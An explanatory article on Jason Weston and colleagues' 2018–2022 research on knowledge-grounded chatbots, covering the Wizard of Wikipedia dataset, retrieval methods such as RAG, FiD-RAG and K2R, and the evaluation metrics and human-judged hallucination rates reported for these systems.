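# Jason Weston's work on knowledge-grounded dialogue and retrieval to reduce hallucination, 2018–2022

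## What problem was Weston's group trying to solve, and what did Wizard of Wikipedia contribute?

Knowledge-grounded dialogue is open conversation in which a chatbot bases its replies on an identified outside text, such as an encyclopedia article, rather than only on what it learned in training. Between 2018 and 2022, Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook AI Research (later Meta AI) wrote a series of papers on such chatbots. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) built a dataset called Wizard of Wikipedia and trained the group's first knowledge-grounded chatbots on it. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) addressed invented facts, and *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021) gave the chatbot a web search engine. Shuster and colleagues (2022) followed with a system called SeeKeR. Weston is the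 last author of all four papers.

### Facts held in the weights

Most research chatbots in 2018 were encoder-decoders, neural networks with two halves. The encoder turns the conversation so far into vectors (lists of numbers). The decoder writes a reply one word at a time, giving every word in its vocabulary a probability based on the conversation and the words already written. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it gives high probability to the replies that people really wrote. The design has no separate store of facts, so if the network can name the capital of Ireland, it learned this from the training text and holds it in its weights.

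In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained an early chatbot of this kind on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. It answered that a cat has four legs, but when asked how many a spider has, it replied "three, i think". It gave ten minus two as seventy-two. It said it was a lawyer when asked for its job, but a doctor when asked what it did.

The group calls errors like these hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that are factually wrong. The training objective makes them likely because it rewards probable wording, and "three" is as natural in that slot as "eight". Shuster and colleagues note that even the largest models mix up facts about two similar people or places, or get a single decisive word wrong. The problem is worst for rare facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analysed facts with no pattern behind them, such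 as birthdays. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

Larger models have filled many of the gaps in stored knowledge, but they still make errors. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of them, meaning they could reproduce a fact when given the passage leading up to it. But they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when questioned without a chance to reason first.

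The information in a model's weights also goes out of date. Komeili and colleagues describe it as "frozen in time" at training, so it doesn't include last night's football score until someone trains the model again.

Retrieval means fetching passages relevant to the conversation, from a fixed collection or from the web, and adding them to the model's input before it replies, so that the decoder can copy facts from them. Microsoft researchers had tried this for chatbots a little earlier. In *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*, Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2017) gave a Twitter-trained encoder-decoder customers' tips about restaurants and shops, and noted that one could add new facts without retraining the system. Retrieval doesn't guarantee an accurate reply, because the system may fetch the wrong passage, or fetch the right one and write something it does not support.

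### What Weston wanted from a chatbot

In a 2019 lecture at Princeton, *Putting together the threads of conversational AI?*, Weston described the goal as a "superhuman conversationalist", for which truth was only one requirement. The properties he listed included "Engagingness", meaning personality, curiosity and diversity, and "Expertness", which the slide explains as "be knowledgeable & correct". He criticized existing chatbots because they "generate and hope" instead of grounding their replies in concrete information.

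The relationship between the two properties is less settled than the list suggests. The lecture's conclusions about models present being knowledgeable as one of two ways to be engaging (the other is being fun to talk to), and the slide no longer mentions correctness. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020), a position paper published a year later with Weston as a joint first author, also puts expert knowledge under "engaging content". It defines success as an agent that people prefer, on average, to a human conversation partner. People can prefer an agent that is wrong, and the group's first experiments measured preference.

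### How the dataset was made

Training a chatbot to use outside text requires examples of people doing so. Tweets and film subtitles help little, because there is no record of what the writer was looking at, if anything. Ghazvininejad and colleagues had taken existing tweets that named a business and matched them to tips about it. Dinan and colleagues objected that such data leaves it unclear when the knowledge is useful, and they paid crowdworkers to hold conversations with the source text in view.

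Each conversation paired two workers, an apprentice and a wizard. The apprentice played a curious learner who wanted to go into depth on a topic. The wizard's job was to inform the apprentice, using passages from Wikipedia that the apprentice could not see. The name alludes to Wizard of Oz experiments, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. The 1,365 topics, each linked to a Wikipedia article, included commuting, Gouda cheese, podcasts and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Annotators derived the topics from the stated interests of characters in an older dialogue dataset, so that they would be ones people chat about.

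Before each of the wizard's turns, a program searched Wikipedia using each of the last two turns of dialogue. It showed the wizard the opening paragraphs of the seven articles that best matched each turn, along with the first ten sentences of the article on the conversation's topic. The program matched words and short phrases, giving rare ones more weight, and was not trained. From about 61 candidate sentences per turn, the wizard clicked the one the reply would be based on or an option to use none, which wizards chose 6.2% of the time. The wizard then wrote the reply, under instructions not to simply parrot the source.

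In one conversation, the apprentice says they work as a lifeguard. The wizard clicks on a sentence saying that lifeguard services in some areas also carry out mountain rescues, then replies that they have heard of this and asks whether it is part of the apprentice's job. The clicked sentence is the gold knowledge for that turn, and a model can later learn to produce the reply from the conversation and that sentence. The label records which sentence the wizard used, but the reply can still go beyond it. The same wizard goes on to mention having "just been around beaches", a personal detail that an encyclopedia could not support. Outside researchers later audited how often the human replies go beyond their source.

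The finished dataset has 22,311 dialogues and 201,999 turns. Dinan and colleagues split the test conversations into two halves, one covering 533 topics that also occur in the training data and the other covering 58 topics that don't. The unseen topics are the fairer test of retrieval, since the model is unlikely to have learned from conversations about them. The dataset is still in use. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) draws on its dialogues for a new collection about how people refer to things in conversation.

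### The Transformer Memory Network

Dinan and colleagues trained models to replace the human wizard. These models combine the Transformer, by then the standard network for text, with the memory network, an older design from Weston's group that looks up entries in a store of text. They produce each reply in three steps.

First, the same word-matching search program fetches candidates, using separate queries for the topic and each of the last two turns. The system then splits the results into sentences and puts the article's title in front of each.

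Next comes attention, the step that selects. A Transformer encoder turns the dialogue *x* and every candidate sentence *m*ᵢ into vectors. The match between the dialogue and a sentence is the dot product of their two vectors, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one:

αᵢ = exp(enc(*x*)·enc(*m*ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(enc(*x*)·enc(*m*ⱼ))

The generative model keeps only the sentence with the highest weight. It joins the full encoding of that sentence to the encoding of the dialogue, and the decoder uses both to generate the reply.

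Dinan and colleagues built this in two versions. In the end-to-end version a single network selects the sentence and writes the reply, and it trains on both jobs at once with the loss

L = (1 − λ)·L_NLL + λ·L_knowledge

L_NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the human reply, which is small when the decoder assigns high probability to the wizard's actual words. L_knowledge is small when the attention is concentrated on the sentence the wizard clicked. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. When λ is zero, the network must learn which sentences are useful from the replies alone, and it does this poorly. On seen topics, it picked the wizard's sentence 13.4% of the time, compared with 21.1% when L_knowledge was included.

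The two-stage version trains two separate networks, a selector and a writer. The selector can then be as strong as possible, but the writer gets no indication when the selector has chosen the wrong sentence. Dinan and colleagues therefore used knowledge dropout, withholding the knowledge sentence from a fraction of the training examples. The writer learned to produce a sensible reply from the dialogue alone and relied less on the selector's choice.

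They also trained models that rank all the replies in the training set and return the best match for the current conversation instead of writing a new reply. The paper calls these retrieval models, but "reply-selecting" is clearer because they retrieve ready-made replies. In the version with knowledge, the ranking also depends on a weighted sum of all the candidate Wikipedia sentences.

### Choosing the right sentence

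Choosing which sentence to use turned out to be the limiting step. The best selector picked the same sentence as the human wizard 25.5% of the time on seen topics and 22.9% on unseen ones. Random choice scored 2.7% and 2.3%, and word overlap 5.8% and 7.6%. These scores understate performance because they accept only one sentence, when several about Gouda may serve a reply equally well. Prior training on Reddit conversations mattered a great deal for new topics. Without it, a Transformer selector fell from 22.5% on seen topics to 12.2% on unseen ones.

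For the written replies Dinan and colleagues used two automatic scores. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the human reply. For a reply of N words it is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(wₜ | *x*, w₁ … wₜ₋₁))

and a perplexity of 40 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to choose among 40 equally likely words. Lower is better. F1 measures word overlap between the model's reply and the human one. If P is the share of the model's words that occur in the human reply, and R the share of the human's words that occur in the model's, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R), usually multiplied by 100. Neither score knows anything about truth. If a person wrote "The tower opened to the public in 1889" and a model writes 1989, seven of the eight words match and F1 is 87.5.

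| Generative model | Perplexity, seen | Perplexity, unseen | F1, seen | F1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | 41.8 | 87.0 | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| End-to-end, own choice of sentence | 63.5 | 97.3 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Two-stage with knowledge dropout, own choice | 46.5 | 84.8 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| End-to-end, gold sentence | 23.1 | 32.8 | 35.5 | 32.2 |
| Two-stage with knowledge dropout, gold sentence | 28.6 | 43.7 | 30.6 | 28.0 |

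When the end-to-end model had to choose its own sentence, it did worse than a model with no access to Wikipedia on every score except F1 on unseen topics, where it gained 0.4. The two-stage model did better. It beat the model without knowledge on both F1 and perplexity on unseen topics, where one would expect looking things up to help. On seen topics, its F1 was about one point higher, but its perplexity was worse. For comparison, a program that repeats the other speaker's last message gets an F1 of 13.8 on seen topics.

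All the results improve when the models are given the gold sentence. F1 for the end-to-end model doubles on seen topics and more than doubles on unseen ones. Some of that gain is automatic, because the wizard wrote the reply from that sentence, so the model is given many of the wizard's words. Still, the gap between the middle and bottom rows shows that the models could use a good sentence when they had one, but usually did not have the one the wizard had used. Much of the group's later work went into better retrieval, including RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder, two designs from question answering that let a model draw on several passages.

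### What people thought of the chatbots

For the human evaluation, crowdworkers picked one of two or three topics, chatted about it with a model for three to five turns, and then rated how much they liked the conversation on a scale of 1 to 5. Of the 546 rated conversations, 100 were between two people.

Knowledge clearly improved the ratings of generative models. On seen topics, ratings rose from 2.11 without knowledge to 2.92 for the two-stage model, and on unseen topics from 2.54 to 2.93. Roller and colleagues later summarized this as 26% more engaging on average. But raters preferred the models that selected human-written replies, with or without knowledge from Wikipedia. On seen topics, these models scored 3.43 with knowledge and 3.33 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. People rated other people at 4.13.

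Dinan and colleagues also computed the overlap between each speaker's messages and the opening of the Wikipedia article on the topic, as a rough measure of how much knowledge the conversation contained. On seen topics, the two-stage model scored 30.0, while people chatting without Wikipedia, who mostly made small talk, scored 11.1. The wizards in the dataset, who had Wikipedia open, scored 43.3. High overlap can also come from copying, and the generative model did copy long fragments, sometimes after the phrase "I don't know, but I do know that".

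The raters scored how much they liked their conversation partner, and nobody checked systematically whether the replies were true. Dinan and colleagues did informally read 20 conversations from each setting, noting typical faults, and they starred the clear factual mistakes in the sample dialogues they printed. The reply-selecting model, asked what to visit in Ireland, recommended Thrace, Crete and the Ionian Islands. The two-stage model told a fan of Granny Smith apples that they had been grown for thousands of years in Asia and Europe, which is true of apples in general but not of that variety. Dinan and colleagues judged the two-stage model's statements generally accurate, with an occasional wrong date, name or word, but they gave no error rate for it or for the model without knowledge. A chatbot that states many more facts has many more chances to get one wrong, and the liking scores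 don't show whether adding knowledge made errors more or less common.

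## Does retrieval reduce hallucination, and by how much?

Dinan and colleagues measured how much people liked a chatbot with retrieval, but not how often it was wrong. In 2021 Shuster and colleagues had judges check individual replies for errors. On topics absent from the training conversations, the judges found errors in 68.2% of replies from a model without retrieval and 7.9% from the best model with retrieval.

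The retrieval models adapted RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder, two designs that other Facebook researchers had published in 2020 for answering factual questions. Conversation is harder for such systems than factual questions, which usually name their subject. A conversation can pass through several subjects, and the latest message may be just "me too!", which names none of them.

### Dense retrieval

The 2018 system searched Wikipedia by matching words, so a message about "getting to work" might not bring up the article on commuting. Dense retrieval compares vectors instead. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained two encoders, one for questions and one for passages, so that a question and a passage that answers it get similar vectors. If *x* is the question or conversation and *z* is a passage, the probability of choosing *z*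 is

p(*z* | *x*) ∝ exp(d(*z*) · q(*x*))

where d(*z*) and q(*x*) are the two vectors and ∝ means "proportional to". The Transformer Memory Network used the same calculation to choose among about 60 sentences. Here it covers all of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. This is feasible because the passage vectors don't depend on the conversation, so a computer can calculate them once and store them in an index. At each turn the system encodes only the conversation, then looks up the passages with the best-matching vectors, typically five. The full index takes up 81 GB, and Shuster and colleagues also released a 2.7 GB compressed version that performs slightly worse.

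On question-answering benchmarks, dense retrieval was 9 to 19 percentage points more accurate than a strong word-matching program, based on the top 20 passages each returned.

### RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token

Once the system has several passages, it has to combine them into one reply. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, attached each passage to the input separately and ran the generator on each pair. Their generator was BART, an encoder-decoder with 400 million weights. They then averaged the predictions, giving more weight to passages with a higher retrieval score. There are two versions of this. RAG-Sequence averages over whole replies:

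p(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ_z p(*z* | *x*) · Πᵢ p(yᵢ | *x*, *z*, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

RAG-Token averages at every word:

p(*y* | *x*) ≈ Πᵢ Σ_z p(*z* | *x*) · p(yᵢ | *x*, *z*, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here *y* is the reply and yᵢ is its *i*th word. In RAG-Sequence, each passage has to account for the entire reply, while RAG-Token can draw on a different passage for each word, which helps when the passages complement each other. When Lewis and colleagues used RAG-Token to generate a quiz clue about Hemingway, it took *The Sun Also Rises* from one passage and *A Farewell to Arms* from another.

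The same flexibility can mix up facts. Suppose a user asks where and when a footballer was born, and the system retrieves passages about two players with the same surname. One passage supports (Paris, 1977), the other supports (London, 1931), and they have equal weight. Given either passage, the generator assigns probability 0.9 to that passage's city and 0.1 to the other city. It does the same for the year, independently. The probability of the false combination (Paris, 1931) is then:

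- RAG-Sequence: 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09
- RAG-Token: (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

(London, 1977) is just as likely, so RAG-Token puts half of its probability on players who don't exist, compared with 18% for RAG-Sequence. This happens because RAG-Token's passage weights stay fixed during the reply, so after "Paris", the London passage still has half the weight in choosing the year. In practice the gap may be smaller, because a real generator also uses the words already written and can produce a year that matches them.

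Human judges also found errors in fewer of RAG-Sequence's replies (9.6%) than RAG-Token's (17.0%). But they rated only 100 replies per model, so the 7.4-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points and could be due to chance.

Both versions learn what to retrieve without anyone labelling the right passage. If the human reply is more probable given one passage than given the others, training adjusts the query encoder to score that passage higher. The passage encoder stays fixed because changing it would mean recalculating the index. Shuster and colleagues measured the effect in conversation by checking how often the top five passages included the wizard's gold sentence. For a retriever trained only on questions, the rate was 13.8% on seen topics and 11.1% on unseen topics. RAG training on Wizard of Wikipedia raised these rates to 36.8% and 33.7%. The system still missed the gold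 sentence about two times in three, although another passage may sometimes have served as well.

### Fusion-in-Decoder and FiD-RAG

*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) proposed Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), in which the encoder reads each passage separately, alongside the question. FiD then joins the resulting vectors end to end instead of averaging predictions, so the decoder can attend to every passage at once as it writes each word. Encoding the passages separately means the encoder's computing time grows only in proportion to their number.

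FiD does not use the retrieval scores when it generates a reply, so training it does not improve the retriever. That matters little for question answering, where good retrievers already existed, but it is a handicap in conversation. Shuster and colleagues therefore trained a RAG model on the dialogues, then trained a FiD model with the RAG model's retriever. They called the combination FiD-RAG.

Two other changes, RAG-Turn and re-ranking, each improved some automatic scores but left far more errors than FiD-RAG. RAG-Turn retrieves separately for different turns of the conversation, so that one subject doesn't crowd out the rest. Re-ranking uses a more precise network to rescore the passages found by the first search. Judges found errors in 15.6% and 21.0% of replies from the two RAG-Turn models they rated, and in 20.9% of replies from RAG-Token with re-ranking.

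### Knowledge F1

Ordinary F1 compares the model's reply with the human reply, much of which may be small talk. Shuster and colleagues introduced Knowledge F1, which applies the same formula to the model's reply and the gold knowledge. A reply that copies the gold sentence scores 100. The human wizards, who were told not to parrot their source, averaged only 35.9 on seen topics, so a higher score does not always mean a better reply.

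The table gives the results on unseen topics. All the models use BART as the generator, and those with retrieval read five passages.

| Model | Perplexity | F1 | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | 18.9 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| FiD, retriever trained on questions | 15.1 | 19.9 | 20.4 |
| RAG-Token | 14.5 | 21.7 | 20.8 |
| RAG-Token with re-ranking | 13.2 | 21.8 | 24.3 |
| FiD-RAG | 13.5 | 20.4 | 27.8 |

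FiD-RAG's Knowledge F1 is 85% higher than BART's alone, while its ordinary F1 is less than two points higher. Most of the gain comes from the better retriever, since FiD without it scores 20.4. Dense retrieval made less difference than one might expect from the question-answering results. When the group replaced it with word-matching search in RAG-Token, Knowledge F1 on the unseen validation topics fell only from 22.7 to 21.6. Restricting the search to the openings of the roughly 3,000 articles that the dataset covers raised Knowledge F1 to 26.3, so much of the difficulty lay in searching all of Wikipedia.

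Like ordinary F1, Knowledge F1 measures word overlap, not factual accuracy. If the gold sentence is "The museum opened in 1902 and burned down in 1931", the reply "The museum opened in 1902 and burned down in 1977" scores 90 because nine of its ten words match, even though the last date is wrong. The reply "It was destroyed by a fire in 1931" is correct but scores 22, because it shares only "in" and "1931" with the gold sentence.

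Across the nine models that people rated, Knowledge F1 nevertheless had a correlation of −0.95 with the hallucination rate, compared with −0.55 for ordinary F1. Part of that correlation comes from the model without retrieval, which is far from the others on both measures. Among the eight retrieval models alone, the paper's figures give a correlation between −0.7 and −0.8. Knowledge F1 is useful for comparing similar systems, but it can't replace checking the replies.

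### What the judges found

The judges were researchers from the lab that ran the study. They rated 100 of each model's replies to conversations on unseen topics. They saw each reply alongside the conversation, the human wizard's reply, the gold knowledge, and the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the model's reply. They marked a reply as a hallucination if some of it was factually incorrect or "an admixture of ideas", and as knowledgeable if it contained some correct knowledge, so a reply could be both.

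| Model | Passages | Hallucination | Some correct knowledge | Engaging | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% | 81.8% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% | 80.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% | 90.1% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |

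The paper describes the result as "reducing hallucinated responses by over 60%". That matches the drop of 60 percentage points from 68.2% for BART to 7.9% for FiD-RAG, which is a relative reduction of 88%. With 100 replies per model, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 77% for BART and from about 4% to 15% for FiD-RAG. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain, but sampling error can't explain it. The share of replies with some correct knowledge also rose from 34.1% to 96.1%, so FiD-RAG did not reduce hallucination by avoiding facts.

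In one of the paper's examples, BART wrote that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. FiD-RAG gave the correct birth year, 1977, but added that he was the current manager of the club Monaco, a job he had left by then but held when the group's copy of Wikipedia was made. Retrieved facts are only as current as the collection they come from, although replacing the collection is easier than retraining a model. Lewis and colleagues tried this with 82 political offices whose holders had changed between the end of 2016 and the end of 2018. Their RAG system named about 70% of the office-holders correctly when its copy of Wikipedia matched the year in question, and 12% or fewer when it didn't.

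The human ratings call for caution because the judges worked in the same lab as the people who built the models. BART retrieves nothing, so its replies came without a passage, and the judges could probably identify them. The passages shown with the other models' replies may also have made those models' claims easier to confirm. These problems could shift the rates somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points.

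The choice of conversations is a bigger limit, because every topic in Wizard of Wikipedia has a Wikipedia article and the models searched Wikipedia. The group also trained models on CMU_DoG, a set of conversations about films, where the benefit was much smaller. On that dataset's standard validation set, Knowledge F1 rose from 4.3 without retrieval to 4.9 with FiD-RAG, while ordinary F1 fell from 15.6 to 15.3. Nobody rated those replies for errors. The group's other papers use different conversations and judges, so their error rates differ.

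The gain in accuracy may have come with less engaging replies. The share of replies rated engaging fell from 85.5% for BART to 78.0% for FiD-RAG, which is within sampling error for 100 replies. It fell further for RAG-Sequence, to 71.2%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Shuster and colleagues attribute the drops to replies that stick too closely to the retrieved text. They conclude that factuality "does not seem to sacrifice conversational ability". The consistency results support this conclusion, since consistency rose for FiD-RAG, but the engagingness results support it less, since all eight retrieval models scored below BART.

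### Why more passages made things worse

A model given more passages is more likely to have the right one, and Izacard and Grave found that reading more passages improved question answering. When they raised the number of passages from 10 to 100, FiD's accuracy improved by 3.5% on one benchmark and 6% on another.

In conversation, FiD-RAG's hallucination rate rose from 7.9% with five passages to 19.8% with 25, a larger difference than sampling error would normally produce. The share of replies with correct knowledge fell from 96.1% to 81.4%. On seen topics, Knowledge F1 fell from 27.7 with five passages to 21.2 with 25 and 15.9 with 100, which is below BART's score with no passages. On unseen topics, however, perplexity and ordinary F1 were both slightly better with 25 passages than with five, so a team that relied on them would have chosen the less accurate system.

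RAG-Sequence was the exception, with a Knowledge F1 that stayed between 27.4 and 27.9 whether it used one passage or 50. It conditions on each passage separately, so an irrelevant one with a low retrieval score has little influence on the reply. FiD's decoder attends to all the passages at once and has to learn which ones to ignore.

Some of the decline may have occurred because the group varied the number of passages when the models were used, but not when they were trained. In Izacard and Grave's earlier tests, a FiD model that trained on five passages and then read 100 answered 37.8% of one benchmark's questions correctly, against 46.5% for a model that trained on 100. The mismatch could account for much of the fall at 50 or 100 passages. It is a weaker explanation at 25, because in at least one of the group's comparisons the FiD models had trained on 20.

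### Larger generators used the knowledge less

The group also tested three sizes of BlenderBot, its own family of chatbots trained on online discussions, as the generator, while keeping RAG-Token and five passages. As the model grew from 90 million to 400 million to 3 billion parameters, Knowledge F1 fell from 23.9 to 23.2 to 20.2 on seen topics and from 21.3 to 20.5 to 18.7 on unseen topics, though perplexity improved. Shuster and colleagues suggest that the largest model relied on its conversational fluency and made less use of the retrieved passages.

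This was not true of T5, which Google trained on general web text. Its large and base versions had almost the same Knowledge F1. BlenderBot's training on chat may therefore matter as much as its size. Nobody rated the BlenderBot replies for errors in this study either. A lower Knowledge F1 means less overlap with the wizard's source, so a larger model could be stating other true facts.

### Extra passages and current models

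Irrelevant text still misleads some models, but the effect is now often small. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu et al., 2026) tested three models on 270 questions, each about one long document. The models received that document alone or with two or four others that did not contain the answer. With four extra documents on a similar topic, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 70.7% for gpt-5-mini and from 74.4% to 68.2% for grok-4.3. Gemini-3.5-flash barely changed, from 73.3% to 72.6%. Four unrelated documents of similar length lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by only 1.5 points, so most of the harm came from documents that looked relevant.

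Text about the wrong person or year, as in the footballer example, misleads models most when the right passage is missing. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions the models could already answer. Adding a true statement about a different person, place or date made the models switch to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, but only 0.9% of the time when the correct statement was also present. False statements still misled the models 21.0% of the time when the correct statement was present.

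The strongest models now lose far more accuracy when the search misses a necessary page than when they have to read extra pages. *VELD-QA* (2026) compares models' accuracy when given exactly the pages they need with their accuracy when given the top three search results. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost 1.9 to 4.2 points when those results included every necessary page, and 35 to 39 points when a necessary page was missing. The older Gemini 2.5 models lost 20 to 26 points even when the results included every necessary page, usually because they cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

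## What was gained by searching the live web and by splitting the task into steps?

The retrieval models of 2021 could search only a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which has little on a local restaurant or a new television series. Komeili and colleagues replaced the copy with a web search engine. The group's next systems, K2R and SeeKeR, also split replying into separate steps. People who chatted with the search-engine systems rated them more knowledgeable and more engaging than chatbots without search. The evidence that web search reduced errors is much weaker than the evidence that retrieval from Wikipedia did.

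### A chatbot that writes search queries

Komeili and colleagues' system has two networks. The first, a query generator, reads the conversation and writes a few search terms. A search engine, Bing in the experiments, returns web pages. The second network, a FiD model, reads the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each of five pages and then writes the reply.

A search engine keeps its own index up to date and ranks pages with methods that engineers have refined for decades. The queries are also in plain words, so anyone can check what the system looked for. Komeili and colleagues also tried the alternative, a dense index of the web, using 250 million passages from a November 2020 crawl.

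Training both networks required examples of people searching during a conversation, so the group paid crowdworkers to produce a second dataset, Wizard of the Internet. The apprentice played a character with a stated interest, such as tennis and Rafael Nadal. The wizards typed their own search queries, whereas in Wizard of Wikipedia a program had done the searching. They then clicked on any sentences they found useful and wrote a reply.

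The dataset has 9,633 dialogues. Wizards searched on about 85% of their turns, and used the results about 80% of the time. Wikipedia accounted for only 8.56% of queries in the validation set, and the pages that wizards selected came from almost 12,000 different sites.

A good query often goes beyond restating the last message. In one dialogue about Dylan Thomas, the talk turned to his death at 39. The wizard searched for "poets who died young" and replied that John Keats was only 26. Keats was actually 25, so training a model on these replies also trains it on some human mistakes.

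### Flat scores and better chats

Searching made little difference to the automatic scores. A BART model without search had a perplexity of 18.7 on the test set, an F1 of 16.9 and a Knowledge F1 of 6.8. With Bing, these became 17.7, 16.8 and 6.9. The dense index did not help. FiD-RAG, which had nearly doubled Knowledge F1 on Wizard of Wikipedia, scored 6.7 here. The choice of training conversations mattered more than searching. A model without search trained on Wizard of Wikipedia instead had a perplexity of 22.3.

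One reason is that only about 25% of searches with the generated queries brought back a page that the wizard had used. Picking the useful sentence out of a page was also a serious obstacle. On the validation set, Knowledge F1 was 23.1 for a model that received the exact sentences the wizard had clicked, and at most 9.6 for models that received the wizard's search results. The 256-token limit may sometimes have cut off the useful sentence.

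The automatic tests also understate what live search can do, because Komeili and colleagues took the text of Bing's results from the 2020 crawl, which excluded anything newer. They did this to keep the comparison with the dense index fair.

In the human evaluation, the system could search Bing live. Crowdworkers played an apprentice, chatted with a model with or without search, and ticked the labels that applied to each reply, giving about 750 rated replies per model. With search, the share of knowledgeable replies rose from 38.6% to 46.5%, and the share of engaging ones from 69.9% to 81.4%. Factually incorrect replies fell from 7.1% to 5.3%, but this difference could be due to chance.

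The 7.1% looks surprisingly low beside the 68.2% that judges had found for a BART model without retrieval a few months earlier. The conversations were different, and so was the way replies were checked. The crowdworkers rated each reply as they chatted, without the gold knowledge that the earlier judges had, so they probably missed many errors.

Komeili and colleagues published examples of both successes and failures. In one success, the model gave the correct address and telephone number for a pizzeria in Princeton. But when asked about the Cardi B song "Bodak Yellow", it named Bruno Mars as a collaborator, although he and Cardi B had worked together only on other songs. In another chat, the search query left out the name of the music venue being discussed. Sometimes the right information was on the page, but the model gave a generic reply.

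### Training the model to copy

A model that has retrieved the right pages may still rely on its weights instead. Komeili and colleagues tried to reduce this with knowledge response regularization, in which the model alternates during training between writing the wizard's reply and writing out the gold knowledge. The second task is easiest to do by copying from the retrieved text, and more training on copying should make the model use the pages more when it replies.

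| Share of copying task | Perplexity | F1 | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.4 | 17.9 | 6.9 |
| 33% | 17.7 | 15.2 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 18.4 | 14.2 | 8.4 |
| 75% | 19.4 | 11.4 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 24.5 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

The technique raises Knowledge F1, but at the 95% setting the gain is less than three points, while F1 falls by about half. The replies contain more of the source and sound less like conversation. Komeili and colleagues left the technique out of their other experiments.

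### K2R: knowledge first, then the reply

The trade-off arises because one network must both find the relevant fact in several passages and phrase a reply that suits the conversation, all in a single pass. In *Reason first, then respond*, Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2021) gave each job its own step. Their design, Knowledge to Response (K2R), first generates a knowledge sentence *k* from the conversation *x*, using a model of p(*k* | *x*), and then generates the reply *y*, using a model of p(*y* | *x*, *k*).

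On Wizard of Wikipedia, the knowledge model was a RAG model trained to produce the sentence the wizard had clicked. The reply model was a plain BART trained to produce the wizard's reply from the conversation and that gold sentence, so it never had to search or choose between passages. The separation also makes errors easier to trace, because researchers can read the knowledge sentence. For example, when an apprentice asked about two particular psychologists, the knowledge model produced a general definition of psychology, which no reply model could have turned into a good answer.

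Expert annotators rated replies to 100 turns on unseen topics, using the definitions from the group's earlier hallucination study.

| Model | Hallucination | Knowledgeable | Engaging | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | 64% | 32% | 52% | 65% |
| RAG | 16% | 94% | 66% | 81% |
| K2R | 7% | 92% | 53% | 80% |

K2R hallucinated less than half as often as RAG, but its replies were no more engaging than those of BART without retrieval. With 100 replies per model, the differences between K2R and RAG in hallucination and engagingness are both borderline statistically significant. K2R's 7% hallucination rate is also about the same as the 7.9% that FiD-RAG achieved in the earlier study without a separate knowledge step. K2R's replies may have been less engaging for the same reason as in that study, where the retrieval models stuck too closely to their source.

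K2R's reply model does not check the knowledge sentence it is given. In one test conversation, the apprentice has a new husky puppy and says that huskies must be working dogs in the north. K2R generated the knowledge sentence that huskies take part in sled dog racing and based its reply on it. Adolphs and colleagues then replaced that sentence with an invented one, in which companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic. K2R answered, "Yes, they are used as delivery dogs by companies such as Starbucks." An operator can correct such a system by supplying a true sentence, but the system will also use a false one in its reply.

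The reply model relies on the knowledge sentence this heavily because the sentence was always the correct one in training. This reliance also explains why K2R's perplexity on seen topics was 17.9, against 11.5 for RAG. When the knowledge model picked a different sentence from the wizard's, the reply model still put most of its probability on the words of the sentence it was given. Adolphs and colleagues therefore trained another version in which they sometimes swapped the correct sentence for a random one. A score from 0 to 10 in the input indicated how likely the sentence was to be correct. Replies relied less on the knowledge sentence when the score was set to 0 and more when it was set to 10. The operator has to choose the score, however, and the method does not detect which sentences are wrong.

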